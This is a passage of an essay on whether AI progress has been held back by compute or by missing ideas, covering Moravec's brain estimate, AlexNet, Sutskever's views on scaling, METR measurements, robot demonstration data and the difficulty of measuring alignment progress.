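In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec, who blamed slow progress in AI on weak computers, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. He started with the retina, which he estimated detects edges and motion about 10 million times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

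The predicted hardware arrived on time. In 2012 a $500 graphics card could do 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second, and Nvidia's leading gaming card of 2022, at about $1,600, could do roughly 8 × 10¹³. But the estimate was of the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and the stalls were mainly about the computing power needed to train one. AlexNet needs about 1.5 billion operations to name the objects in one picture, and an ordinary computer could have managed that long before 2012. Training it took about 300 million times as many operations. An image researcher who asked in 2005 whether computers were fast enough to run a good vision program would have answered yes and concluded that ideas were missing.

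At Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a machine running for 20 years, the time a person takes to grow up, would perform 6 × 10²² operations. GPT-3's training took about five times that. The closeness of the two numbers may be a coincidence, since people and language models learn from very different things. But anyone could have done the multiplication in 1998, and it would have given a better idea of the compute needed than most researchers had.

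The makers of AlexNet made a simpler forecast in 2012, that their results would improve "simply by waiting" for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Both did help, but waiting for them was not enough. The large gains of the next two years came from new designs that needed the faster GPUs but used the same pictures.

### Is AI short of ideas again?

Sutskever also made that forecast, but he now says nearly the opposite about current models. He told Patel in November 2025 that AI went through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and is now going back to research with much bigger computers. By scaling he means enlarging a known recipe, above all pre-training, in which a network learns to predict vast amounts of text. Companies like scaling because the gains are predictable, while research might produce nothing. But text is finite, and he does not believe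 a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

Sutskever's main evidence for a missing idea is that models generalise much worse than people. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and then, when told about it, bring back the first. He compares models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he clarified within days of the interview that scaling will keep bringing improvements without a stall, but that something important will still be missing.

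He also thinks that ideas are fairly cheap to test. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the Transformer became the standard design only after people had confirmed it with more and more compute. The comparison at Apple supports Patel here, since the LSTM overtook the Transformer only in the larger networks. A small test can show that an idea works without showing that it is the best one. (Sutskever has an interest in the answer, because his company has raised $3 billion for research, less than its largest rivals.)

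A year later, METR's results show that progress has not stalled on the tasks it measures, but not what caused that progress. A time horizon measures what a model can do, regardless of how much larger networks, better methods and further training each contributed. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Many people call using more compute for this scaling. Sutskever "wouldn't even call it scaling", because the model learns rather little from each long attempt and a better method could use the same compute more productively. The progress METR measured is therefore a success for scaling under the broad definition, but under Sutskever's it may be the result of new ideas.

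Tasks without a checkable answer are closer to what worries Sutskever. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. The weak results give some support to Sutskever's diagnosis, but the gap is closing without any publicly known change of the size he has in mind.

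AI is also speeding up research, which makes his question harder to ask. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, which on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up.

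If these estimates are right, a company can partly buy ideas with compute, by running more copies of a model that does research, and no longer has to choose between looking for ideas and looking for machines. In 2025, Patel put this possibility to Sutton as a thought experiment in which the number of researchers grows in step with compute. The evidence is thin, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be read in several ways.

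### Robots and the missing demonstrations

Among current fields, robotics most resembles the old stalls, because robots still handle unfamiliar objects clumsily and researchers disagree about the reason. Many companies train networks on demonstrations, in which a person guides a robot's arms or wears a recording device while doing a task. The company Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of such recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. It also reported that its networks' errors fell along a regular curve as the data grew.

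Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, had argued a few months earlier that this will take too long. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that a large language model learns from, and robots have nothing comparable. Generalist's recordings amount to 31 years. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years' worth would take about 1,700 years, or about 12 years if the collection doubled every year. Nobody knows whether robots need that much, because an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then having them collect data as they work.

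Brooks thinks the recordings are the wrong kind. In a 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he points out that the hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while most demonstrations record only what a camera sees and how the joints move. If he is right, a million more hours of such recordings would help little. The field would need better sensors and a way to record touch, which is an idea about data, like the one behind face detection. Sutskever suspects that evolution equipped people for movement in a way that robots lack. He told Patel that robots can become dexterous with huge amounts of simulated training, but that they seem far from learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does.

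Generalist's curve tracks how well a network predicts the next movement, a kind of evidence that has misled people before. A robot can get 99% of its movements right and still drop the cup. A curve of completed tasks in unfamiliar kitchens, extended to the reliability a customer would accept, would be better evidence of which side is right.

### Alignment research

Some researchers make a similar argument about alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to do what people intend. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that many serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some methods for making models safe work only on large ones. On this view, alignment researchers in 2010 lacked capable models to study, much as image researchers in 1995 lacked GPUs. Sutskever has moved in the same direction, telling Patel in 2025 that he now cares more about releasing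 AI gradually because even most people who work on AI cannot imagine systems that do not exist yet.

It is harder to tell when a stall has ended in alignment than it was in vision or translation. When AlexNet arrived, both skeptics and supporters of neural networks could see the breakthrough in its test score within a day. Translation researchers had BLEU and human judges. Alignment researchers have many tests but no agreed score for success, and a model can behave well in a test for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Better models give researchers more to study and have probably ended one kind of shortage. But without an agreed score, researchers can't draw the kind of learning curve that Moore drew for speech, so it is hard to tell how much more capable models would help or whether a missing idea is holding up progress.
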